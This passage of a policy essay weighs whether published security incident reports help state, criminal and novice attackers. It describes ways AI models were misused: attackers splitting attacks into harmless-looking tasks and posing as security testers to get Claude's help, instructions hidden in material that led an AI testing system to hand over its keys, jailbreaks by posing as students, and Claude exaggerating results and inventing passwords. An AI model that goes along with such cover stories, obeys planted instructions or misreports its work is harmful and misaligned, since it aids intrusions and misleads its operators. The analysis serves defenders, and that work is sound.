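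RAND's second catalogue, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the theft of the techniques and know-how that go into building a model, rather than its weights. It lists 44 routes, most of them carried over from 2024. The six new ones include looking over someone's shoulder and drawing an employee into an indiscreet conversation. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, but an insight may fit into a few sentences. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that even the idea behind the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. An incident report is a much better channel than a phone call, because a company that explains what an intruder was looking for, and why it was valuable, could give the insight away itself.

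The companies are still some way from being able to keep out a determined state. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that some developers had committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders (OC3), while others had made no public commitment.

### What the leading services already have

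The best services would probably learn nothing from an account of a known technique. In Nevo's view, intelligence agencies have historically been decades ahead of everyone else in thinking of new kinds of attack. Nevo gives the example of differential cryptanalysis, which broke the great majority of earlier encryption systems. Its official discovery dates from the late 1980s, but IBM later revealed that its researchers had known about it since the mid-1970s and had discussed it with the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service.

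States can also collect zero-days in ways that nobody else can. Chinese regulations require any researcher or organisation with a footprint in China to report the flaws it finds to the government, which, Nevo says, passes them to its own hackers. A sufficiently capable service can also break into the systems through which researchers report flaws to software makers, and so receive a steady supply of other people's discoveries. Reporting a flaw privately instead of publishing it may therefore keep it from criminals but still deliver it to the intelligence service that the company most wanted to exclude.

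Published accounts are also a biased sample of what states do. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the most highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Public operations are disproportionately those that someone detected, and a leading service may find their methods rather dated.

This evidence supports the claim that state intelligence services already know a very high share of the techniques in published incident details, but not the broader claim that they learn nothing from them. A service with a hundred zero-days may not have the one a company has just described, and a stockpile of flaws doesn't show how a particular laboratory arranges its servers.

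### How quickly states use published flaws

Several states hurry to exploit new flaws once they become public, which they would have little reason to do if they already had everything they needed. In *From exclusive to widespread*, Zettl-Schabath and Roy examine a flaw in WinRAR, a popular program for compressing files. Criminals had been quietly exploiting it for months before its disclosure in August 2023, which came with sample code showing how to exploit it. Within hours, several state-affiliated groups were exploiting it too.

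This is the best single piece of evidence against the claim. The flaw was in a widely used program and criminals had already found it, so it was the kind of flaw intelligence services were most likely to have stockpiled. Some services may have had it, but the timing strongly suggests that publication gave others something they could use.

Zettl-Schabath and Roy also describe a faster case from January 2026, in which APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, used a newly disclosed flaw in Microsoft Office against European government bodies within 24 hours of its disclosure. They take this as a sign of how quickly the group can now build an attack from a published flaw. But the group may already have known about the flaw and been saving it for later, then used it at once when it became public because it would soon be worthless. The speed of the attack alone can't show which explanation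 is right.

Even a service that has better tools may prefer a published flaw. RAND points out that each time a service uses a secret flaw in common software, it risks exposing a flaw it might have used in many more operations. A published flaw carries no such risk, and using it reveals less about who is behind the attack because so many others are using it too. State groups can exploit a flaw for months after it is fixed. WinRAR's maker released a fix for another flaw on 30 July 2025, after a Russia-linked group had already exploited it. Six months later, Google's analysts warned that Russian and Chinese state groups were among those exploiting it, as reported in SecurityWeek's *APTs, Cybercriminals Widely Exploiting WinRAR Vulnerability*.

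Disclosure also hurts any intelligence service that had a flaw to itself. Zettl-Schabath and Roy note that a flaw loses strategic value as more attackers get hold of it, and that other people's clumsier attacks make detection more likely. Services that didn't have the flaw benefit from publication, but counting only them overstates what states gain as a group.

State-sponsored groups accounted for 53 per cent of the exploits from the first half of 2025 that Recorded Future (2025), a company that tracks hackers, could attribute. Ransomware and extortion groups accounted for 20 per cent, and other criminals out for money for 27 per cent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *State-Sponsored Hackers Behind Majority of Vulnerability Exploits*. Most of the state campaigns were Chinese. Recorded Future's researchers read the figures as evidence that well-resourced state groups are getting better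 at exploiting flaws soon after disclosure.

The 53 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of attacks that states carry out. It covers only cases "where attribution was possible", as DIGIT, a technology news site, reported, and it includes groups that are only suspected of working for a state. Analysts are more likely to identify some attackers than others, because they have followed certain state groups for years and because a break-in at a foreign ministry gets a more thorough investigation than one at a dental practice. In an invented example, states carry out 100 attacks and criminals 400, and analysts attribute half of the state attacks but only 11 per cent of the criminal ones. States then account for 50 of the 94 attributed attacks, or 53 per cent, although their true share of all attacks is 20 per cent. There is also a bias in the other direction, because the best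 state operations never come to light.

Recorded Future counted 161 exploited flaws in those six months and, by DIGIT's account, tied 73 of them to ransomware. That is 45 per cent of the flaws, whereas ransomware and extortion groups accounted for 20 per cent of attributed exploits. Both figures can be right because several groups can use one flaw, but they give quite different impressions of who is doing the exploiting. The number of flaws also varies by source. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation* found 432 with a first sign of exploitation in the same half-year. Attribution is unlikely to get easier. Anthropic says that investigators can no longer rely on an attack's sophistication to identify who is behind it.

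A count of who exploits flaws doesn't show who learned of them through publication. VulnCheck's data come closer to showing this. Attackers exploited 32.1 per cent of the flaws in the data on or before the day of disclosure, up from 23.6 per cent in 2024, so they can have learned little from publication in those cases. The first known exploitation of the rest came after disclosure, although some earlier attacks will have gone unnoticed. These figures cover all attackers, so the proportion for state services alone could be quite different.

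### How often two parties find the same flaw

Publishing details of an unfixed flaw helps a state only if it didn't already know about the flaw. Estimates of how often separate parties find the same zero-day differed widely between two 2017 studies.

RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits dating from 2002 to 2016 to see how many of the underlying flaws had since become public. About 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a stockpile became public in a typical year, and a flaw stayed secret for almost seven years on average. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used public records of more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, the Android operating system and a widely used encryption library. It estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of flaws were independently rediscovered within a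 year.

Much of the gap arises because the studies counted different events. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if it led to publication, so their data omit cases in which another intelligence service found the same flaw and kept it secret. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted cases in which more than one person reported the same flaw. People who report flaws tend to examine the same popular products, often with the same tools, so they are bound to find some of the same flaws. Flaws good enough for a professional's stockpile are probably also harder to find than the average flaw in a public record.

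Neither study measured the chance that a particular service already knows about a particular flaw, which is what a company would need to know. Undisclosed discoveries would raise that chance, but a second discoverer could be anyone and would only occasionally be the service in question. The results still make it hard to believe that states already know about nearly every flaw, since even at the higher rate, four flaws in five went a year without a second recorded discoverer.

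These rates can serve as rough estimates of *k*, the chance that the attacker already knows, which the previous section's test uses. If *k* is 20 per cent, publication lowers the risk only if it cuts his chance of success by more than 80 per cent. If *k* is 5.7 per cent, the cut has to be more than 94 per cent. An update that nearly everyone installs might achieve that, but a warning without a fix almost certainly wouldn't.

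AI has probably made both 2017 rates obsolete, since both studies predate the use of language models to search for flaws. If many people use the same few models to search the same code, they should find the same flaws more often than human researchers working separately did. The rising share of flaws that VulnCheck reports as exploited by the day of disclosure is consistent with this, though better detection could produce the same rise. The study of Anthropic's Project Glasswing discussed earlier is evidence against it, because attackers had not been using the extra flaws that defenders found with AI. But those defenders had a model that attackers did not, so overlap should increase as attackers get comparable models. How far it has already increased is an open question.

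### What states learn about detection

Spies learn less about detection from a published break-in when they could have found out the same things themselves. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an espionage group that it calls GTG-20006. One of the group's operators speaks Russian, and Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, the Russian hackers also known as Cozy Bear. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian or European, and was particularly interested in military drones.

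The group used AI agents to monitor whether common security products detected its malware. When a product flagged a program, the agents altered and rebuilt it until no product detected it. The new version then went onto disposable servers, ready for use against victims. Human operators intervened mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. Defenders used to gain time by learning to recognise an attacker's tools, because the attacker then had to make new ones. Anthropic writes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", though it adds that, for now, attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory".

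By contrast, in its earlier SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, Cozy Bear hid a back door in updates to a widely used network management program. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the attackers picked out more than 200 of them for closer attention. Nevo emphasises that a person controlled each of those intrusions by hand.

GTG-20006 could query a security product directly to learn whether it had caught the group's programs. Such a group therefore learns very little from a published report that a particular commercial tool detects a particular program. Because the group can check for detection itself and will soon be using a program with a different fingerprint, publishing indicators of compromise (traces such as file fingerprints that defenders can search for) may give less protection against future attacks than it once did.

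Indicators can still reveal past attacks, because an attacker who rebuilds his tools can't easily change the traces left in earlier victims' records. The SolarWinds intruders had undetected access for about 14 months before the security firm FireEye noticed suspicious activity on some networks. Nevo says that once investigators knew what to look for, "suddenly we started finding it everywhere".

An intelligence service can buy a commercial security product and practice against it, but it can't buy a copy of an AI laboratory's own monitoring, and testing the real system risks detection. If a laboratory reports that it caught an intruder when an unusually large file left its network, a service planning its own theft learns to send the weights out slowly, in small pieces. If the laboratory adds that the intruder had already spent three weeks reading internal documents, the service also learns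 which part of the operation it doesn't need to rush. Without the report, it would have learned these things only through a failed attempt.

### What a state cannot easily find out for itself

The same reasoning applies to a laboratory's internal layout. RAND distinguishes between flaws in software that everyone uses and flaws in the software a particular target runs. To find the second kind, an attacker must first learn which products the target has. Nevo thinks that looking for the second kind is more likely to succeed against a given organisation, because it will be using a niche product somewhere that few people have examined. An incident report that names the product gives the attacker that information. The intelligence service still has to find a flaw, but it has the staff to do so.

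Incident reports can also help attackers find the people who have access to a model's weights. Nevo asks the head of an AI company to imagine 50 employees with full access to the weights, each with a 98 per cent chance of not stealing them. The chance that none of the 50 steals the weights is only about 36 per cent (0.98⁵⁰). A foreign intelligence service looking for someone to bribe or blackmail would want to know who these employees are. A report that identifies the team whose accounts an intruder used would narrow the search considerably.

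The stronger each layer of a company's defences, the more a published description of a hole in one layer can multiply an attacker's chance of success. RAND recommends four independent layers of security against standard state operations and eight against the most serious. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of four independent layers, the chance of getting past all of them is one in 10,000. A report that describes a reliable way through one layer raises that chance to one in 1,000. If the attacker could get past each layer half the time, the same report would only double the overall chance, from one in 16 to one in eight.

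RAND published its catalogue of general attack methods openly, but to protect against states it recommends, among other measures, that a company designate the details of its weight security system as sensitive. A company writing up a theft could make the same distinction. Saying that the intruder stole an employee's password and used it to get wider access would give a leading service little, because every such service has done this many times. The company could help such a service a great deal if it named the system that accepted the password, described a flaw that remains open, or admitted that nobody reviews the access records.

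Less capable states need separate treatment, since the argument that states already know everything is really an argument about a few of the best. A smaller service may have trained staff, money and legal protection, and still lack the decades of research that put the leaders ahead. That would place it in the middle-skill zone. The earlier illustration assumed ten leading services, and publication helped half of one. If there are also 40 lesser services, and half of them could use a technique while 40 per cent of those had never come across it, publication helps eight. (These figures are invented too.)

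Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training method is of little use to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, although they could sell it to someone who has them. A small state that learns how to steal weights can more easily use what it steals, because running a finished model takes far fewer resources than building one. Zettl-Schabath and Roy cite Coruna, a commercially available kit for breaking into iPhones, as a sign that zero-days are no longer available only to the richest states. A government that can buy a working tool has less need for a published description, however detailed. But vendors are unlikely to sell an up-to-date account of how a particular AI laboratory guards its weights.

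## Criminal groups and other attackers of middling skill

Most attackers in the middle-skill zone are criminals, and in theory they should gain the most from a published incident. That holds only if they read such reports and then bother to copy what they find. Criminals seldom discuss their reading with researchers, but people hostile to two large ransomware gangs have leaked the gangs' internal chats. (Ransomware gangs break into companies, encrypt or steal their data, and demand money.)

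### What two gangs read

In February 2022 a Ukrainian security researcher published the chats of Conti, a gang that had just declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The leak contained more than 168,000 messages, according to *Money Over Morals* (2023). Krebs on Security (2022) reported that Conti employed between 65 and more than 100 people and took in at least $180 million in 2021.

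Some of those people kept up with security research. BushidoToken's *Lessons from the Conti Leaks* (2022) describes the gang as "quick to leverage newly disclosed techniques" and reproduces a message from a member who had been reading reports on Turla, a Russian espionage group. SecurityWeek reported that other members analysed work published by major Russian security companies. *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, by Flores, Huq and colleagues, mainly tests whether AI can rebuild malware from a published analysis, but it also mentions several discussions of public security posts in the chats.

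In August 2021 a member called "giovanni" shared a manual for PetitPotam, an attack on the system that Windows computers use to check who is logging in. The manual let colleagues use the technique even if they could not have followed the original research, so a gang of a hundred needs only one member who can. The earlier illustration had three criminal groups in ten reading a given report, which looks too low for groups organised like this one.

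But Conti also did its own research, so it would already know a larger share of any published details. Its "Reversers" unit looked for new flaws, and in July 2021 a manager told the unit to start studying the test version of Windows 11, before Microsoft had released the product. Eclypsium's *Conti Targets Critical Firmware* describes how members probed a small controller inside Intel chipsets for undocumented commands, hoping to plant malware where the operating system couldn't see it. They had working prototype code about nine months before Eclypsium wrote. Eclypsium saw no sign of a new flaw in the chats, but known flaws would often have been enough, because most organisations seldom update that part of a computer.

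Conti also spent several thousand dollars a month on security products, partly to check which of them caught its malware. According to Eclypsium, the gang could get past as many as eight well-known products and struggled with at least three. It learned this without AI agents or any defender's report. Criminals with a similar budget can therefore test their malware much as the Russian espionage group described earlier did.

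The second leak came from Black Basta and contains about 200,000 messages from September 2023 to September 2024, according to SecurityWeek. In *Exposing CVEs from Black Bastas' Chats*, Garrity counted 62 catalogued software flaws in the messages. Members brought up many of these within days of the makers' warnings, so somebody in the gang was evidently following the news closely. They discussed three before the official catalogue listed them, because the catalogue lagged behind the makers' own notices.

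Mentioning a flaw in a chat doesn't prove that the gang used it. Attackers had exploited 53 of the 62 flaws, but Garrity can't say how many of those attacks were Black Basta's. The other nine, for which VulnCheck had no earlier evidence of exploitation, are better evidence of what the gang needed from a publication. Six of the nine had public sample code. The gang tested one of these, a flaw in Microsoft Outlook, and reported that it worked well.

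In another case, a member wanted to attack Exim, a widely used email server, and complained of not finding "a single PoC" (proof of concept, sample code that demonstrates an attack), but he was still collecting a list of Exim servers. The gang also considered buying an exploit for a Windows flaw that had no known public code. Public knowledge of a flaw was enough to put it on Black Basta's list, but for these two flaws the gang still had to find, buy or write the code. That fits the distinction between a technique and a working artefact, although a gang with the resources to develop exploits could presumably have written the code itself if the target had been worth the effort.

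### Reading up on a particular victim

Bug bounty submissions resemble incident reports more than general security research does, because each describes a weakness in a particular company. According to Anthropic, one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates mentioned earlier appeared to scrape these submissions from HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes. He also claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had broken into and extorted.

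This is the best available evidence that criminals look for published accounts of a chosen victim's weaknesses, but it is weak. It concerns one attacker, Anthropic says only that he "appeared" to do this, and none of the examples shows that a submission gave him a way in.

Most of the affiliates' intrusions began with stolen credentials. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, automatically took them apart and searched the code for passwords and access keys that developers had left there. A criminal who can find a company's keys in its app has little need to read about the company's last breach. Anthropic also says that none of the hacking operations it described in September 2026 relied on an entirely new technique. If the affiliates do read incident reports, they probably learn more from the names of a company's suppliers and systems than from an explanation of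 how phishing works.

### Why many criminals keep their old exploits

Many attackers ignore most of the public information they could read. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) observe in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* that attacks at scale use about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases. They attribute this to the effort of building a reliable exploit, which an attacker has little reason to make while an old one still earns money.

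They model an attacker who can already exploit some share of *N* machines. Owners gradually update these machines, so his income falls. He can add a new exploit at a one-off cost *C*, which would extend his reach to a further share Δθ of the machines. If *r* is his income from each machine, λ the rate at which owners update, and δ the rate at which he discounts future income, he puts off the new exploit when

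*C* / (*rN*) > Δθ × δ / (λ + δ)

The left side is the cost of the exploit relative to the most he could earn. The right side is the extra reach it would give him, scaled down because owners will update those machines too. If the new flaw is in a software version he can already attack, Δθ is zero and he has no reason to pay anything for it.

To test the model, Allodi and colleagues used records that Symantec, then one of the largest antivirus companies, had gathered from more than a million computers. They extracted the data in July 2013, and it covered up to three years of attacks on each computer. They paired earlier attacks with later ones on similar machines, recorded the days between them, and checked whether the later attack used the same flaw. This gave them about 2.3 million observations.

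Repeated attacks on the same flaw were by far the most common. A later attack became more likely to target a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about a fifth used the same exploit. An earlier paper, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that the rate at which new exploits arrived depended on how often the software changed, rather than on time or knowledge of the flaw. This finding counts against the view that disclosure drives attacks.

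In one exception, attackers used two different flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, although the second gave them access to no additional machines. Allodi and colleagues looked up the exploit code in a public archive and found that the code for one flaw was essentially a rearrangement of the code for the other, with different variable names. The second exploit had taken almost no work to make. They note that as *C* approaches zero, their model reduces to the older view that an attacker will use any flaw he can.

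Publication matters in this model mainly because it changes *C*. An incident report that names a flaw lowers the cost a little, by saving the attacker some searching. A clear account of the technique lowers it further, and working code removes most of it. The study therefore doesn't support publishing exploit code, though it suggests that merely announcing another flaw in a product criminals can already break into will change little.

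The study has some serious limits. The records don't identify individual attackers, so the slow turnover could also mean that only a few people can write exploits. Allodi and colleagues think the busy underground market in exploits makes that unlikely, but they can't rule it out. Their regression explains only about 10 per cent of the variation in how many machines were attacked. The data also predate AI models that can write exploits. Those models would reduce *C* even if nobody published anything.

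The model covers mass attackers, who want as many machines as possible and mostly get their exploits from a shared pool, whereas Black Basta preferred a few rich companies. In the model, a higher income from each victim shortens the wait for a new exploit, which suggests that such a gang would adopt flaws faster than someone infecting home computers. Even so, both Conti and Black Basta showed interest in old flaws. Tenable's *ContiLeaks* lists a 2018 flaw in Fortinet's remote-access software among those that Conti and its affiliates used, and a member of Black Basta described one flaw as "Old but not forgotten".

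A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 hid instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system processed, and the system handed over its access keys. He then tried the same approach on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with small changes for each. His stated goal was to get into an unreleased Claude model, but he never did. He found the technique himself, but anyone who learned it from a detailed report could have repeated it with as little effort, and four days gives thirty companies very little time to act on a warning.

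The earlier count of 45 criminal groups helped by a published technique therefore needs two corrections. If the leaks are a good guide and 90 per cent of groups, rather than 30, have somebody who reads such things, the total rises to 135. If only one in five of those would bother to use the technique, because the rest are doing well with what they have, it falls to 27. Both new figures are as invented as the old ones. If the company also publishes working code, the second correction largely disappears and the total goes back towards 135, so the amount of work the report leaves for criminals matters more here than whether they read it.

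### The campaign Anthropic described in 2025

The leaked chats and Symantec's records concern ordinary software flaws. The best-known test case for AI incidents began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic detected a group that it named GTG-1002 and believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

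The group had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. People chose the targets, and the system divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password. It gave these to separate copies of Claude, so that each job looked harmless by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving approval.

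The published account of GTG-1002's campaign is most useful to attackers with fewer resources than the state group that ran it. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on free security tools and put its programming effort into connecting them to Claude. A competent criminal could do the same. Anthropic acknowledged that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out such attacks, and wrote that the techniques "will proliferate across the threat landscape".

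Critics complained that the report gave defenders no indicators of compromise, and one said it gave capable hackers a blueprint. The first complaint is accurate, since Anthropic listed no network addresses or file fingerprints in 2025, but it had privately notified affected organisations and the authorities, who had the most immediate use for such details. In September 2026 it published indicators for several other groups.

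"Blueprint" is a fair word for part of the report. It includes a diagram of the system, an account of the attack in six phases, a list of the functions that the group's custom tools provided, and the cover story that persuaded Claude to help. It doesn't include ready-to-use prompts or code, so a beginner could not build something similar from it, but an attacker of middling skill who programs well could.

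The report also states that Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it was sustained, and that at its peak the group was making several requests a second. An attacker reading this would learn to slow down and spread the work over more accounts. He would also learn to check Claude's results, because Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords that didn't work. The warning about invented results helps defenders judge how far to trust such systems, but it is hard to see which defender outside Anthropic needed to know what had triggered its alarm.

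### Whether the report spread the method

In September 2026, Anthropic described attackers using the same method, ranging from state services to a lone French-speaking hacktivist who targeted 42 organisations, most of them connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. The method spread after the earlier report, as Anthropic had predicted, but neither the timing nor the prediction shows that the report caused the spread.

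Some of the apparent spread may come from better detection. After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic extended its monitoring to cover this sort of activity and began work on early detection of autonomous attacks, so it would probably have found more of them in 2026 even if the number had stayed the same. Anthropic also didn't choose its cases to be typical, so they can show that some attackers in each class use a method, but not how common it is. Still, the range of people involved makes it unlikely that better detection explains all of the apparent spread.

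Free software is the strongest rival explanation. PentAGI, a publicly available framework that coordinates AI agents to attack a system, provides much of what GTG-1002 had to build. Anthropic says several operations it investigated, including those of GTG-50020 and the French hacktivist, ran on such frameworks or derivatives of them. Their operators could download a framework, so they didn't need the 2025 report to learn how to build one.

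The report could still have contributed by giving them the idea. Somebody who reads that a state used AI agents to break into government agencies may look for a tool that does the same. The attack would then have depended on both the report for the motive and the framework for the means. Bostrom warned of this kind of effect, in which a demonstration can prompt imitation. It would be very hard to detect. Press coverage of the campaign could have produced it without anybody reading the technical account, in which case leaving the architecture out of the report would have made little difference.

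Better models are another explanation. Letting AI run an attack makes sense only if the AI is reliable for hours at a time, and each new model makes the approach more attractive to people who have never heard of GTG-1002. Anthropic attributes the change mainly to the hacking skills of AI models, which it thinks have removed the advantage in labour and tools that states once had over individuals.

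Finally, people may have arrived at the same design independently. GTG-1002 did so without a report to copy. Months earlier, in June 2025, Anthropic had identified an attacker who used Claude in a similar way but with people directing the work more closely, so the method was already developing before Anthropic described its mature form. In 2026 Anthropic found a group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, whose lead agent distributed work to many subordinate agents and kept notes between sessions. GTG-1002's system had both features, but the resemblance is poor evidence of copying, because attacking several targets at once requires dividing the work, and continuing it across sessions requires saving notes.

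On balance, the public frameworks and better models explain the spread more convincingly than the report does. They account for how the attackers were able to do it, whereas the report could have enabled only those skilled enough to build a system from a description. The report may well have sped up some of those people, but nothing Anthropic has published shows how many, and none of its 2026 hacking case studies mentions an operator who had read the 2025 report.

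### How to tell copying from coincidence

Copying is easiest to prove when attackers copy code. Conti's source code leaked along with its chats, and within weeks a hacktivist group called NB65 was attacking Russian organisations with a modified version, as BushidoToken noted. The leak also included advice from senior members to junior ones on how to work through an intrusion and get paid, according to Silent Push's *Consequences*. Investigators could recognise the code, but a rival gang that followed the advice would look like any other competent gang. Researchers will therefore tend to find copied artefacts and miss copied know-how, so the lack of proven cases of copied know-how is little reassurance.

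The online game Tensor Trust has provided a rare measurement of copying. Each player wrote instructions for a language model guarding a virtual bank account, and tried to break into other players' accounts by prompt injection. Players could read every attack on their own account. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed 563,349 attack records from 2023 and 2024. They compared the attacks each player had received with similar ones circulating at the same time that had never reached that player.

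When an attack broke a player's defences, the player used it within a week in 10.0 per cent of cases, compared with 0.03 per cent for matched attacks the player had not received. Players who were already attacking others did most of the copying, and newcomers did little. Players copied attacks that almost worked about as rarely as those that plainly failed.

An incident report would have a smaller effect than the game did, because the game's players received complete attacks that they knew worked, could copy them in seconds, and were playing under rules that rewarded copying. Even so, they left nine out of ten successful attacks unused in the week after receiving them, which gives some support to the idea that attackers don't use everything available to them. For the GTG-1002 question, the comparison group is more useful than the percentages, because Chen and colleagues knew which players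 had seen which attacks and so could separate copying from coincidence.

Anthropic could attempt something similar, since it has the conversations in which attackers built their systems. The most direct evidence would be requests in which users pasted or quoted the 2025 report and asked Claude to build what it described. Finding many would show that those users drew on the report, but finding none would prove less, because a careful attacker could read the report elsewhere and describe the design in his own words, or use another company's model.

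A group that began building its system before November 2025 can't have got the initial design from Anthropic's report, though it may have borrowed improvements later. PentAGI's release history could show whether the features that later attackers used were already in its public code before the report came out. If they were, anyone who downloaded the code didn't need the report to get them.

Shared details would be stronger evidence of copying if they were arbitrary. Many engineers would independently give their system a memory, but few would independently choose the same odd order of steps or the same five divisions between tools. Anthropic also knows details of GTG-1002's system that it left out of the report, and could compare how often the published and unpublished details appeared in later cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that the published features rose from 5 to 35 per cent of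 cases and comparable unpublished ones from 5 to 30 per cent. Publication would then account for about 5 of the 30 percentage points, and the rest of the rise would have happened anyway. The comparison would overstate the effect of publication if Anthropic had withheld the features that were hardest to reproduce, because those would have spread more slowly anyway.

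## People with little technical skill

Beginners gain little from an incident report unless it contains something they can use without understanding it. Even ready-made exploit code requires a target and some idea of what to do after gaining access. A jailbreak only has to be copied into a chat window, so it is the detail in an AI incident report that a beginner is most likely to be able to use.

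### Describing a jailbreak and printing it

A company can say that a user got past its safeguards, describe roughly how, or print the words that did it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) takes the second approach in its account of a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. He kept standing instructions for Claude in a file, and the report prints a simulated version with the headings intact and most of the contents replaced by descriptions in square brackets. Readers learn that he claimed to be an authorised security tester and that the file covered stealing passwords, but they get nothing that would work if pasted into a chatbot.

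Withholding the exact wording of a jailbreak protects less than withholding the code that exploits a software flaw, because some jailbreaks are little more than a cover story. In November 2025, Google reported that attackers were posing as students or researchers to get restricted information out of its models. Anyone who reads that can try the same lie. The exact wording helps a beginner more when the safeguard resists simple lies and the prompt that beats it is long or unusual, because a beginner is unlikely to come up with that prompt alone. The company can block a prompt it knows about, but the same wording may still work on another company's model.

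### Who copies public jailbreaks

One section of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes the jailbreak attempts it covers as "basic and based on publicly available prompts". Computer Weekly reported that Google had seen only a "handful", all low-effort. In one attempt, a hacking group pasted public prompts into Gemini, Google's model, and added a request for code that would encode text from a file and write it into a program. Gemini supplied a routine script for converting one data format into another. When the group asked for the same script in a different programming language, Gemini refused.

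The group in that example was an "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for skilled and usually state-backed hackers, so even people who could have done better were copying public prompts. Google's report dealt with government-backed hackers and propagandists, and its handful of cases can't show how often ordinary users try the same thing. The count is also probably too low, because a company can search its logs for a published prompt but will have more trouble spotting a reworded one. The figure is also old, and by May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale".

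Attackers with more resources can find their own jailbreaks. In September 2026 Anthropic described a rival AI developer that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, to try to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the developer built a larger campaign on the ones that worked. A beginner can't run such an experiment, so a published list of the successful prompts would help him far more than it would help the developer.

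Many beginners may not have needed a jailbreak. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems with possible military uses. Of those who had AI models to help them, 89.6 per cent gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. This doesn't show that they defeated the safeguards, because some questions may never have triggered any, and some participants had experience in testing models. The models date from 2025, and Anthropic has since put stronger biological safeguards on its recent ones. The stronger a safeguard is, the more a prompt that beats it helps someone who couldn't have written one, so the case for withholding exact wording should get stronger as safeguards improve.

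### What trials with novices found

Biological weapons could do the most harm, but making one takes more than instructions. The attacker also needs materials, manual skill and enough experience to notice when something has gone wrong. Several trials in 2025 and 2026 measured how much AI models help novices with this kind of work. None of them tested incident reports, but they still offer some evidence about publication, because the comparison groups could search the internet and so had access to much of what has been published on the subject.

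*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models, with safety filters turned off. The tasks modelled the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. Participants received no protocol and had to work out for themselves which materials to use.

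Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, and 68.8 per cent of it succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

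The trial was too small because the work proved harder than the planners had expected. They had assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It also used models that are now well out of date, so it probably understates how much AI can help a novice today. But the free laboratory and materials made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether these studies overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

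The group without AI is more informative about the effect of publication. Its members had eight weeks, a laboratory and the published literature, and 93 per cent of them failed. One more document would have to be far better than what was already online to change that result much. If a perfect guide got every novice through the cell-growing task, and those who needed it then did as well on the other tasks as those who didn't, completion would rise from 6.6 to about 12 per cent (6.6 ÷ 0.553). A perfect guide to one of the harder tasks could raise it further, but those tasks also depend on skills that are hard to learn by reading.

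Novices do much better when the whole task is on a screen. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest, and AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. (This is a rise of about three and a half times. The paper says 4.16 times, but that figure is a ratio of odds.) *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review, concludes from this result that AI may help novices substantially more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. The same is probably true of written instructions. If so, the laboratory trials are a poor guide to hacking, which a beginner can do entirely at a keyboard.

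One of Zhang and colleagues' problem sets comes close to testing the effect of a publication. For a long exercise in virus design, every participant received the published paper describing the underlying method. Novices without AI scored 0.582 and those with it scored 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant, whereas AI helped on the other seven sets. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants who had the right paper needed only to read it, not to search for the information. If so, a document that gathers the right information in one place can give a novice much of the help that a model does.

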